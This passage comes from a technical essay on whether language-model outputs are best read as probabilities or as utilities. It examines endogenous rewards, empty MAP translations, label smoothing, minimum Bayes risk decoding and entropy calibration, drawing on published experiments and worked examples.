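V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the total reward ranks the answers by probability. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search showed that the most probable output, which has the highest reward, can be empty.

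Plain maximum likelihood determines the total reward up to a constant for each prompt, but not how the total divides among the tokens. For example, adding 5 to every logit at the second position changes no probability, but it lowers the first token's reward by 5 and raises the second token's by 5. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* points out this kind of shift, and *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) used the same freedom to train a single model as both a language model and an energy-based model.

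Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed what the full IQ-Learn method adds to maximum likelihood. In their version, the loss at each position is

$$-\log P(y_t) + \lambda \big( V(s_t) + \log P(y_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \big)^2$$

where γ is a discount factor that can reduce the weight of later rewards. The expression in brackets is the token's recovered reward, so the extra term penalises large rewards and ties the scores at neighbouring positions together. A shift of 5 at one position would now change the loss. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary maximum likelihood.

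They fine-tuned models with up to 3 billion parameters on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. The extra term improved the quality of the output slightly and its diversity more. On small sets of summaries, models trained by maximum likelihood overfitted and got worse as training went on, while those with the extra term did not. The term lengthened each update from 189 to 196 milliseconds with the smallest model, and by about 30% with the largest. So inverse reinforcement learning can differ from next-token training, but only when it changes the objective.

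### What the error bounds guarantee

Li and colleagues also proved two theorems about the quality of the endogenous reward. Both assume that the people who wrote the training text were maximising some unknown true reward plus entropy. The model's error, ε, is the largest difference between its log-probability for a token and the true one, over all tokens and contexts.

Theorem 1 limits the error in comparing two answers to the same prompt. With the usual unit for the scores, the probability that one answer is better under the recovered reward differs from the probability under the true reward by at most Hε/2, where H is the length of the answers. If no token probability is off by more than about 1% (ε ≈ 0.01), the limit is 0.5 for answers of 100 tokens. For 200 tokens it is 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Real models make much larger errors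 on rare tokens, so the theorem guarantees very little for them.

Theorem 2 sets an upper limit on how far a model falls short of the human writers in true reward. The limit is proportional to H²ε for the original model and to Hε for the model trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. Li and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning corrects errors that build up along a sequence. But the original model's shortfall may be far below its limit, so the two limits don't establish that the new model's shortfall is smaller. Blondel and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that plain imitation can succeed without needing more demonstrations for longer tasks.

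The improved model in Theorem 2 maximises the endogenous reward with no entropy term. Since the total reward ranks answers by log-probability, this model always gives the most probable answer, which is MAP decoding. The theorem would then favour the empty translations over random samples from the same model. That isn't a contradiction, because the guarantee is weak when ε is large, and the true reward in the theorem is whatever makes the writers' behaviour optimal, which may not be what readers would call quality.

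### The triviality objection

The main objection to this view is that the equivalence holds for every softmax model, good or bad. Take any model with positive probabilities P_a and let the reward for token a be log P_a. If a chooser picks tokens with probabilities c_a instead, her expected reward plus entropy is

$$\sum_a c_a \log P_a - \sum_a c_a \log c_a = -\text{KL}(c \,\|\, P)$$

This is never above zero and reaches zero only when c equals P, so the model's behaviour is optimal for its own log-probabilities. The same argument applies to a complete language model when c and P are distributions over whole outputs.

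An untrained network with random parameters passes this test. So does a forecaster who gives heads a 99% chance on the 70% coin, because her forecasts are optimal for a reward of log 0.99 for heads and log 0.01 for tails. Describing a network as a reward maximiser in this sense gives no information about what it has learned. The assumption in the two theorems has the same weakness, since human writing must also maximise some reward plus entropy. The mathematics doesn't address the substantive claim, which is that this reward reflects what people value. Common mistakes and clichés would have high rewards just because writers produce them often.

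Li and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so even complete knowledge of the expert's choices would not identify the true reward. They therefore make no claim about the absolute size of the rewards and analyse only comparisons between answers.

A parallel objection applies to the probability reading. Even an untrained network's softmax outputs are formally probabilities, so calling a model's outputs estimates of true probabilities is informative only if someone checks them against observed frequencies. The equivalent check for the utility reading is to compare the recovered rewards with independent judgments of quality.

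### Whether the recovered rewards are useful

Li and colleagues ran this check on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They calculated the endogenous reward of each answer with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and counted how often the better answer scored higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table also shows results for Skywork-Reward, the best of four models trained on preference data, and for a method that asks the same Qwen model whether an answer is good and uses its probability of "yes" as the score.

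| Method | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9% | 74.4% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Probability of "yes" | 70.7% | 65.3% | 57.8% | 64.6% |

The endogenous reward matched a purpose-built judge without any extra training, which is a good result, but on hard pairs it did no better than guessing, and asking the model directly worked better. Its choices also changed with the instructions. On pairs of answers to academic questions, it picked the preferred answer 77% of the time with a prompt that asked for an academic style, and only 30% of the time with a prompt meant for entertainment.

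But the Qwen model had already gone through instruction training, which may have raised the log-probabilities it assigns to good answers. The test therefore can't show that next-token prediction on ordinary text produces a useful reward. A comparison with the base version of the same model would have been more informative.

The tested score also differs from the one in the theorems. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, reasoning that earlier tokens influence the rest of the answer. On RM-Bench, every token from about the 50th on counted for 3% as much as the first. With unequal weights, the soft values in the middle of an answer no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on the constants that maximum likelihood leaves undetermined. The score may still work well in practice, but its success isn't direct evidence for the theory.

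In their mathematics experiment, Li and colleagues used the endogenous reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B further. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with the largest gain on Minerva (12.1% to 22.8%) and the smallest on the school competition AIME 2024 (19.0% to 20.4%). In the example they print, the original model drifted into nonsense and computer code, while the retrained one gave a short, clear solution. Training a model to prefer outputs that it already finds probable is similar to lowering its temperature. They tested both versions at a temperature of 0.6 and don't report the original's accuracy at a lower one, so lowering the temperature might have produced part of the gain without training. They describe their results as initial.

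Wulfmeier and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between maximum likelihood and full inverse reinforcement learning. They generated outputs with their fine-tuned models, added up the recovered rewards for each output, and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and standard measures of quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rewards and the quality measures rank the outputs in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated.

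| Task | Measure of quality | Reward from IQ-Learn | Reward from maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | Correct answer, no calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The IQ-Learn rewards contain information about quality, though least in mathematics, where only the final number counts. The maximum-likelihood rewards contain almost none, which is evidence against the claim that every language model already includes a good judge. However, the IQ-Learn models had an advantage in this test because they also trained on some of their own outputs, which the method treats as worse than the human examples. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that this was important for consistent correlations. The comparison may also be unfair to maximum likelihood because it pools outputs from many prompts. The total reward includes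 a constant for each prompt that maximum likelihood doesn't determine, and those constants could hide a relation between probability and quality among answers to the same prompt.

The evidence that log-probabilities are useful rewards is therefore good where training changed the objective or used more than plain text, but weak for plain maximum likelihood. The best-known evidence against it is the likelihood trap, in which human ratings of GPT-2's text rose with log-probability and then fell. Such a reward is of some use for comparing ordinary answers, but it is a poor target for a search because the highest scores don't go with the best text.

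### Differences between scores

For a single choice, the random-utility and probability readings predict the same frequencies from the same scores, so no observation can distinguish them. The only difference is whether the gaps between scores are called utilities or log-odds. Huang and Yuan also allow the scores to be read both ways, but they pair the utilities with their dual probabilities instead of the softmax probabilities. The real disagreement is with the purely ordinal version of their theory, in which gaps between scores have no meaning.

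Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the same one always scores higher, by 1 in some contexts and by 4 in others. As ordinal utilities, the scores are equivalent in all these contexts because they rank the tokens the same way. As log-probabilities or random utilities, they imply that writers choose the higher-scored token 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 4.

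The improvements from narrow beam search, which Huang and Yuan left unexplained, are some evidence that the gaps matter, because the search weighs a loss at one position against gains at later ones. They don't show that the gaps are the right size, since beam search also helped Meister and colleagues' networks whose softmax outputs were far too flat. Whether a gap of 1 corresponds to 73% is a question about calibration.

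## Does a bad most-likely output show that the probabilities are wrong?

When a translation model gives its highest probability to an empty output, its probabilities look wrong. Huang and Yuan turn this impression into an argument:

1. Translation has an essentially unique right answer.
2. In such a task, the output with the highest true probability is the best one.
3. The model's most probable output is bad.
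4. So the model's probabilities are not the true ones.

The reasoning is valid, and exact search has confirmed that the most probable output is often bad. The argument therefore depends on whether translation has one right answer, and whether that would make the most probable output the best one.

### One meaning, many wordings

Huang and Yuan hold that each sentence in the WMT'14 data has only one correct translation, word for word, and that in translation generally, all correct answers at least share the same meaning. But in their own figures, one person's translations scored only 42.5 BLEU against another's, which is evidence against the word-for-word claim. A dataset with one translation per sentence also can't show that no other translation was possible.

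Yoshida and colleagues point out that a Spanish–English dataset may contain "Hola" only once, translated as "Hello", although "Hello there" and "What's up?" were also possible. The misspelled greeting "Hello wrold" has only one likely correction. A good model can learn from its other examples that a phrase tends to have more possible translations than a misspelling has likely corrections.

The number of good translations of a sentence grows quickly with its length. If translating a sentence involves 20 independent choices between two equally good words, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally good translations. A perfect model has to give each of them a probability of about one in a million.

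In 2020 Eikema and Aziz defended the view that translation models output probabilities. They argued that nobody should trust MAP decoding, which picks the most likely translation, when that translation has a probability as low as one in 10,000. Huang and Yuan reply that such a low probability is a sign of error, because the true distribution should be highly concentrated. That is true only if there is one correct wording, because a correct model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same meaning and give even the most likely one a very low probability.

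### When the mode is the best output

Huang and Yuan define the utility of an output a as its average similarity to the outputs that could occur:

$$U(a) = \sum_y P_{\text{true}}(y \mid x)\, \delta(a, y)$$

where δ measures how similar two outputs are. If δ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, U(a) is simply the true probability of a, so the mode is the best output. The proof is correct, but exact matching is an odd goal for translation. Whichever of the million good wordings a person happens to write, it gives no credit for the other 1,048,575.

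If only one output can occur, that output is the mode and is best under any measure of similarity. For the more realistic case of many wordings with one meaning, the proof replaces the average similarity with the maximum, so an output gets the highest score if it matches any output that could occur. The mode gets this score, but so does every random sample from the true distribution, so the proof gives no reason to prefer the mode.

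The proof also requires every output with a nonzero true probability to be a correct answer. Under this requirement, an empty translation counts as fully correct even if only one training pair in a billion has one.

### A perfect model with an empty mode

Suppose one in every 1,000 training pairs has an empty translation, and the rest are spread evenly over about 1.05 million good wordings. A perfect model of this data gives the empty output a probability of 0.001 and each good wording about 0.00000095. The empty output is the mode, about 1,050 times as probable as any single good translation, yet 99.9% of samples are good. MAP decoding returns the empty output because it picks the most probable string, and the probability of the correct meaning is split among all the good wordings.

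Greedy decoding avoids the empty output because, at the first token, the end marker has a probability of 0.1% and each of the two possible opening words has nearly 50%. Beam search usually avoids it too, assuming that every good wording has 20 tokens, one for each choice, and that a finished output stays in the beam only while it ranks among the k best candidates.

| Tokens so far | Partial translations | Probability of each | Rank of the empty output |
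|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4995 | 3rd |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 33rd |
| 9 | 512 | 0.0020 | 513th |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00098 | 1st |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00000095 | 1st |

Beam search with a width of 512 or less drops the empty output by the ninth token and returns a good translation. A wider beam keeps the empty output until the tenth token, when every partial translation has become less probable than the empty output, so the search returns it. Greedy decoding therefore works and exact search fails, even though the model has no errors.

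Yoshida (2023) makes the same point in a doctoral dissertation, *Making the Most of your Model*, using the example of a faulty television. If one frame in 1,000 is blank, and more than 1,000 different pictures are equally likely to come next, a perfect predictor assigns the blank frame the highest probability.

Even a tiny share of bad data can make a bad output the most likely one. Yoshida and colleagues consider a dataset in which one of ten bad outputs sometimes replaces the good one. If a sentence has 20 good translations, a good one remains the most likely output until a third of the data is bad. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, a bad output becomes the most likely once more than about 8 in 10³⁰ of the data is bad.

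However, a perfect model would not explain the bad results of pure sampling. In the example, only one sample in 1,000 is bad, while samples from Huang and Yuan's network scored only 5.4 BLEU. The example also doesn't explain the loops that greedy decoding produced with GPT-2, because greedy decoding never reaches the junk in the example. And it assumes that the training data contains empty translations, but Huang and Yuan say their data had none.

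### Typical outputs

In probability theory, it is common for the most probable outcome to almost never occur. Yoshida borrows the example of tossing a coin 100 times with a 60% chance of heads each time. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time. But the single most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but its probability is still only about 7 in 10²³. Getting 60 heads is far more likely than getting 100 because so many different sequences contain 60 heads.

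In information theory, an outcome is typical if its information content, −log P, is close to the entropy. For the 100 tosses, the entropy is 67.3 and the standard deviation of the information content is about 2. The all-heads sequence has an information content of 51.1, about eight standard deviations below the entropy. In the translation example, the entropy is 13.9, and each good wording has that same information content, while the empty output has only 6.9.

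Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, proposed that people prefer text with close to the expected amount of information, because text with much less seems dull and text with much more is hard to follow. They tested this with BART, a summarisation model, and a version of GPT-2 that they fine-tuned to write stories. For each prompt or article, they averaged −log P over 100 samples from the model to estimate its entropy. Five people rated each output from a range of decoding methods, along with human texts.

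Human texts and the best-rated outputs had an information content close to the model's entropy, while most of the worst-rated outputs were far too probable. Text within one standard deviation of the entropy was rated significantly higher than text outside that range. This fits the likelihood trap. Meister and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it covers only English.

A typical text can still be bad, though. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of a spelling error. A typical story has about ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (They give this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance of an error in every word.) The most probable story still has no errors, so the mode is better than a typical sample. Real data may contain both junk that makes the mode bad and scattered mistakes that make typical samples worse.

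### Junk in real training data

Some translation data does contain the kind of bad examples that the argument depends on. In Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that many translation systems have been trained on, Yoshida found that about 0.39% of the German texts, roughly 7,400, were paired with an empty English text. One of those German texts was 884 characters long. The empty string was the most common "sentence" in the English half. At that rate, eight two-way choices of wording are enough to make the empty output more probable than any good translation.

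Ott and colleagues tested the effect of junk directly in 2018 by adding training pairs in which the "translation" only copied the source sentence. According to Yoshida, copies in 1% of the pairs lowered the BLEU score of beam search with a beam of 20 by 3.3 points. Copies in 10% of the pairs cut accuracy by more than half for every decoding method except greedy decoding. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because they controlled the amount of junk and reproduced the advantage of greedy decoding.

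One objection is that developers filter out empty translations before training, so any probability a model still gives the empty output is an error. Yoshida accepts this but calls the error a mistaken generalisation, since filtered data can still contain truncated translations. In one Europarl pair, the translation of a German clause meaning "and the lyrics continue" is just "And". A model that learns from such pairs that a translation can stop too early may also give some probability to an empty one.

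Shi, Xiao and Knight offered a related explanation in 2020. Translation models use the same end marker at every position, so what they learn about ending a sentence at later positions can also affect the marker's probability at the first position. Yoshida reports that giving each position its own end marker made beam search produce empty outputs much less often.

The error can also be very small. Huang and Yuan's network gave the empty output a probability of about one in 20,000, and the label smoothing in its training would have added some probability to the end marker. If the true probability is zero, removing the error would lower the log loss by only about 0.00005 per sentence, while the network's average log loss on a human translation was about 42. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct this error, but the error is large enough to make the empty output the mode for any sentence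 with more than about 14 two-way choices of wording. A bad mode can show that a model's probabilities are wrong somewhere, but not that they are badly wrong overall.

### Good modes once the junk is gone

If only a few bad outputs are more probable than the good ones, excluding those bad outputs should leave a good mode. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with exact search on a Chinese–English translation model whose mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences. They searched for the most probable translation of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. The table shows some results for a headline about a bombing in Thailand, with the end marker counted as a token.

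| Most probable translation | Required length | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | none | −7.91 |
| "Four people died" | 4 | −9.22 |
| "In Thailand, four people died." | 8 | −10.37 |
| "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." | 12 | −9.60 |

The 12-token translation is good, and only about five times less probable than the empty output. Other sentences gave similar results, as did a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories. Once empty outputs were ruled out, no other kind of junk appeared, provided the required length was long enough for a complete sentence. On BLEURT, a neural network that scores translations, the unrestricted modes got 27.7 and the 12-token modes 47.9.

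They also checked why the mode is more often empty for long sentences. The probability of the empty output fell only slightly as the source sentence got longer, staying near one in 10,000. The mode became empty more often because the probability of each good translation fell much faster, as in the example with a million wordings.

Exact search at a fixed length is too slow for full-length translations, so for these they used beam search with a classifier, a small network that estimates whether a partial output will end up with the desired property. Bayes' rule gives the score to maximise:

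$$\log P(y) + \log P(\text{property} \mid y)$$

With the base model LLaMA-7B, the property was a high score from a separate network trained to judge answers. Human raters preferred the new outputs for 55.0% of prompts and those of ordinary beam search for 30.5%. But this result depends on the judging network as well as on LLaMA's probabilities, so the fixed-length searches are better evidence about the probabilities. They show that the translation model usually ranks whole translations of a given length sensibly, but not that its probabilities have the right values. Yoshida and colleagues don't claim that current models fit their data perfectly.

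Yoshida reports that Eikema and Aziz compared samples from translation models with human translations and found them similar in length and in the frequency of short word sequences. The samples also lacked the defects of modes and beam-search outputs. They revealed some model error, but much less than the empty modes seemed to imply. Such statistics are a better test than the mode because they draw on the whole distribution, but they can still miss faults, since a sample with a normal length and ordinary phrases can mistranslate the source. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. Yoshida objects that low probability can't fully explain the bad modes, because the fixed-length modes are also improbable and are mostly good.

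### Tasks with fewer right answers

If bad modes occur because a task has many acceptable outputs, they should be rarer in tasks that have fewer. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar tested this in 2022, estimating a task's uncertainty from the number of edits that separate different people's answers. According to Yoshida, they found that MAP-style decoding worked better on less uncertain tasks.

In the same year, Riley and Chiang varied the uncertainty within a single task by training translation models on incomplete source sentences. A model given the whole source does ordinary translation, and a model given none of it simply writes text. Yoshida reports that outputs were less often too short or repetitive when the model had more of the source. The counting argument predicts the same trend for a perfect model. However, Riley and Chiang suspected that their models used context too little, which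 would be a model error, so the trend doesn't prove that the models were right.

Huang and Yuan are therefore right that the most likely output should be good when a task has a single correct answer. Grammar correction is close to such a task, but translation isn't.

### Adding a utility from outside

A method called minimum Bayes risk decoding keeps the model's probabilities but doesn't look for the mode. It chooses the output with the highest expected utility,

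$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, u(a, y)$$

where u(a, y) says how good it would be to output a if y were the right answer. In translation, u is usually a measure of similarity. This is the same expected utility that Huang and Yuan use in their proofs, with the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. MAP decoding is the special case in which only an exact match counts.

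Suppose a model assigns the probabilities in the table to three translations of a German sentence about a late train. The similarity u between two translations is the share of words they have in common. The two English sentences share three of their four words, so their similarity is 0.75. Each has a similarity of 0 to the empty output.

| Candidate | Probability | Calculation | Expected utility |
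|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.40 | 0.40 × 1 | 0.40 |
| The train is late | 0.32 | 0.32 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.75 | 0.53 |
| The train is delayed | 0.28 | 0.28 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.75 | 0.52 |

MAP decoding returns the empty output, while minimum Bayes risk decoding returns "The train is late", because the two good translations support each other.

The software can't add up the utility over every possible output, so it draws some samples and picks the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. Meister and colleagues used 32 samples when they compared this method with other decoding methods. In the example with a million wordings, 32 samples would include no empty output 97% of the time. Even if one appeared, it would have nothing in common with the others, while two good wordings would agree on about half of their words. The method is less useful against scattered mistakes. Yoshida notes that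 if every sample contains errors, the chosen one will too.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding needs more than a ranking. If the three probabilities were 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the candidates would stay in the same order, but the method would now return the empty output, because the empty output would have an expected utility of 0.60 and "The train is late" only about 0.36. The ranking is the same in both cases, so anyone who uses this method is treating the model's numbers as probabilities.

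### Likelihood and usefulness

*Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) studies how often probable outputs are also useful. It lists three reasons for a mismatch: imperfect training, a change in the kind of data, and a change in what people want from the output. For example, suppose someone asks a model trained before Joe Biden's presidency for the shortest first name of a US president. "John" was correct when the training data was collected, but the best answer is now "Joe".

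In a task that turns sentences into facts from a fixed list, most outputs matched the target exactly and had about the same likelihood as the target. In translation, more likely outputs tended to have lower BLEU scores, with a correlation of −0.56 for beam search and −0.52 for greedy decoding. When the goal was to avoid toxic text, the correlation was close to zero.

The translation figure needs careful interpretation. The plots show each output's log-probability relative to that of the human translation. If the correlations use the same scale, an output that reproduces the human translation has a perfect BLEU score and a relative log-probability of zero. A beam search output that differs from the human translation will usually be more probable and have a lower BLEU score, so some negative correlation is expected.

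Josifoski and colleagues conclude that likelihood predicts usefulness well when imperfect training is the only source of mismatch. Their comparison of fact extraction with translation can't establish this, because fact extraction also has far fewer acceptable outputs. In the example with a million wordings, training is perfect and neither the data nor what people want changes, yet the most probable output is useless.

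They also tested a form of beam search that adds a second score, an estimate of how useful the finished output will be. It did at least as well as ordinary beam search, and did better once the estimate contained some real information. For translation, they built the estimate from the correct answer and then added noise, so the experiment shows only what such a search could do if a good estimate were available.

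Huang and Yuan are still right that probabilities alone don't determine the best output. Even with a perfect model of human text, choosing the best output requires some statement of what counts as good, and that depends on the purpose. Yoshida remarks that the most standard wording may suit a technical manual but make fiction dull. But neither minimum Bayes risk decoding nor Josifoski and colleagues' search requires the logits themselves to be utilities. The first uses a measure of similarity as the utility, and the second uses a separate estimate.

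## Does bad sampled text show that the probabilities are wrong?

Sampling is a stricter test of the probability reading than searching for the mode. A perfect model's most likely output can be empty, but its random samples must be as good as human text on average, because they come from the same distribution. Huang and Yuan point out that this holds for any measure of quality, since an average score depends only on how often each output occurs. Their example is a well-known photograph of a dress that people see in different colours. In one survey, 57% saw blue and black (the real colours), 30% white and gold, 11% blue and brown, and 2% something else. A program that gives these answers at random, with these frequencies, is right as often as a randomly chosen person.

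Sampled translations scored 5.4 BLEU and human translations scored 42.5, so the network's probabilities were certainly wrong. It is less clear how large the errors were or whether maximum likelihood caused them.

### The effect of label smoothing

Some of the error was deliberate. Huang and Yuan's network trained with 10% label smoothing, which changes the distribution that training aims for. Let ε be the share of probability that smoothing spreads evenly, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T_a the true probability of token a. The training target for a is 1 − ε + ε/V when a occurs and ε/V when it doesn't. Its average is therefore

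$$T_a\left(1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{V}\right) + (1 - T_a)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{V} \;=\; (1-\varepsilon)\,T_a + \frac{\varepsilon}{V}$$

As in unsmoothed training, log loss is lowest when the model's output equals the average target. With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 37,000, a perfectly trained model gives each impossible token a probability of about one in 370,000, which adds up to almost 10% across all the impossible tokens.

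Each token sampled from this model has a 90% chance of coming from the true distribution and a 10% chance of being chosen uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The chance that all the tokens in a 25-token sample come from the true distribution is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Greedy decoding is unaffected because the formula keeps the tokens in the same order of probability.

In *DC-MBR*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) do a similar calculation for a 30-token translation that is certain to be right. A model with 10% smoothing gives it a probability of 4%, and one with 20% smoothing gives it about 0.1%.

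Stray tokens alone would not reduce BLEU to 5.4, though. BLEU is based on the geometric mean of the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match a reference translation. If 10% of the words in a human translation were replaced at random, a sequence of n words would remain intact with probability 0.9ⁿ, and the geometric mean would fall to 0.9^2.5, or 77%, of its original value. That would lower the human score of 42.5 to about 33, or slightly less because some words consist of several tokens. The network must also have made other errors, whether or not the stray tokens caused them.

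*The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) shows that smoothing also affects beam search, by implicitly penalizing long outputs. If only one translation is possible, each of its tokens multiplies its probability by about 0.9, while the empty output has a probability of one in 370,000. Beyond about 121 tokens, the empty output is more probable than the correct translation. Correcting the probabilities for smoothing before searching raised BLEU by up to 0.3 points with a beam of 4 and 2.8 points with a beam of 200.

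Smoothing accounts for only a small part of the one-in-20,000 probability that Huang and Yuan's network gave the empty translation. The smoothed optimum would be about one-twentieth of that.

### The missing baseline

Huang and Yuan used smoothing for their maximum-likelihood baseline but switched it off for every network in the MABE(λ) family, because they considered it incompatible with learning utilities. It therefore matters which network the dual probabilities came from, but the paper gives conflicting evidence. The main text assumes scores from MABE training when it derives the formula, whereas the appendix describes one smoothed network and applies the decoding rules to it. The appendix also reports that greedy decoding gives the same output with dual and softmax probabilities, which would be expected only if both came from the same network.

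If the dual probabilities came from a MABE network, the comparison also removed the smoothing, and if they came from the smoothed network, the formula would have undone it. Suppose one token is certain to be right. The smoothed optimum gives it 90%, and the entropy of the output is 1.38. The dual formula sets every probability below e^(−1−1.38), or about 9%, to zero, which removes all the wrong tokens and returns the right one to 100%. In either case, one would expect sampling to improve whether or not the scores are utilities.

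The obvious control is to sample from an unsmoothed network with ordinary softmax. Huang and Yuan had such networks, since MABE(1) is maximum likelihood without smoothing. But they reported only greedy scores for them, which were 0.3 to 1 point lower than those of the smoothed networks.

### Samples from unsmoothed networks

Yan and colleagues came closest to running the missing control. They trained English–German networks with different amounts of smoothing and used minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among 10 or 50 samples. The table gives scores on BLEURT, the neural measure of translation quality. For the last column, they lowered the temperature before sampling.

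| Smoothing | Beam search | Best of 10 samples | Best of 50 samples | Best of 10, lower temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 63.8 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| 10% | 64.2 | 41.0 | 52.1 | 67.9 |
| 20% | 64.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 68.3 |
| 30% | 64.6 | 17.1 | 21.0 | 68.3 |

Smoothing hardly affects beam search but makes the samples much worse. If 4% of samples contain no stray token, a set of 10 has a 35% chance of including at least one of these, and a set of 50 has an 89% chance. Without smoothing, the best of 50 samples beats beam search. That comparison is biased toward the samples, because Yan and colleagues used BLEURT both to choose the translation and to grade it, but the bias can't explain the 23-point drop from 10% smoothing.

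Lowering the temperature works because it reverses most of the smoothing. With one right token and a vocabulary of 37,000, the smoothed optimum makes the right token about 333,000 times as probable as any other single token. A temperature of 0.9 raises this ratio to the power of 1/0.9, which cuts the total share of stray tokens from 10% to 2.6%. A temperature of 0.75 cuts it to below 0.2%. In Huang and Yuan's English–German experiment, the same change of temperature raised BLEU from 5.4 to 18.3. When several tokens are acceptable, a lower temperature also changes the proportions between them, so it does not undo the smoothing exactly.

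These results concern the best of several samples. For single samples, the nearest evidence comes from Meister, Salesky and Cotterell's German–English networks. In the group with the least entropy, pure sampling scored about 7 BLEU points below greedy decoding. The gap was 20 points for Huang and Yuan's network, although the tasks differ. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a small network. Turning off smoothing greatly improved the candidates from pure sampling, but they remained worse than those from nucleus sampling or beam search with smoothing.

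So smoothing is probably much of the reason Huang and Yuan's samples are so bad, but unsmoothed networks also produce samples worse than their greedy outputs.

### Why smoothing can improve the calibration of answers

Label smoothing also has a reputation for improving calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), Huang, Lu and Zeng trained several base models to follow instructions, with and without smoothing. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, smoothing lowered the calibration error and barely changed accuracy. It helped the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 more than the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute the smaller benefit to the models' large vocabulary, which makes it harder for a small network to become overconfident.

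Smoothing can improve calibration on a multiple-choice test and still damage samples. Instruction tuning tends to make models overconfident, and smoothing discourages the large gaps between logits that produce extreme confidence. If a model would otherwise assign 99% probability to answers that are right 80% of the time, lowering its confidence improves its calibration, even though the smoothed target is itself slightly wrong. A multiple-choice test also uses only one prediction per question and compares only the answer options, so the probability on thousands of irrelevant tokens doesn't affect the result. That probability does affect samples, because a sampler can draw one of those tokens at every position.

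### How errors accumulate

GPT-2's samples were also incoherent, and researchers have seen the same fault in many language models without attributing it to smoothing. A more general explanation starts from exposure bias, a difference between how models are trained and how they are used. A network learns to predict each token from human text, but when it generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, which may contain kinds of mistakes that never appear in human text.

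Exposure bias doesn't harm a model whose probabilities are right in every possible context, but training gives a network little information about contexts that people don't write. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-2 gave tens of thousands of improbable tokens too much probability in total. Once sampling picked one of them, GPT-2 had to continue a passage unlike what people write.

The initial error can be very small. Suppose a model wrongly puts 0.1% of its probability on tokens that make no sense. Removing this error would lower its log loss by only 0.001 per token, while GPT-2's average log loss on human text was about 2.5. Yet 63% of 1,000-token samples would contain at least one nonsensical token. If the model can't recover from such a token, most long samples end badly even though its next-token probabilities are almost perfect on human text.

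Huang and Yuan object that exposure bias doesn't explain why greedy decoding works well with the same faulty network. One answer is that greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in translation its output usually stays similar to the training data. In open-ended writing, its output can still become unlike the training data by repeating itself, as GPT-2's did.

### Entropy calibration

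In 2020 Braverman and colleagues proposed a test for this kind of failure. A model is entropy calibrated if the average information content of its own samples equals its average log loss on human text:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}\big[-\log P(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{entropy of the samples}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\big[-\log P(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{log loss on human text}}$$

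If a model's probabilities are true, its entropy equals its log loss, because the two averages are over the same distribution. If the entropy is larger than the log loss, the model is underconfident and its samples tend to be incoherent. If it is smaller, the samples tend to be repetitive. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a forecast of 60% has an entropy of 0.67 and a log loss of 0.63, while a forecast of 80% has an entropy of 0.50 and a log loss of 0.64.

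Passing the test doesn't prove that the probabilities are true. A forecast of 50% for the same coin passes, because its entropy and log loss are both 0.69. A language model that always uses each token's overall frequency as its probability would also pass, but it would generate gibberish.

GPT-2 fails, since the perplexities given earlier correspond to an entropy of 3.12 and a log loss of 2.52 per token.

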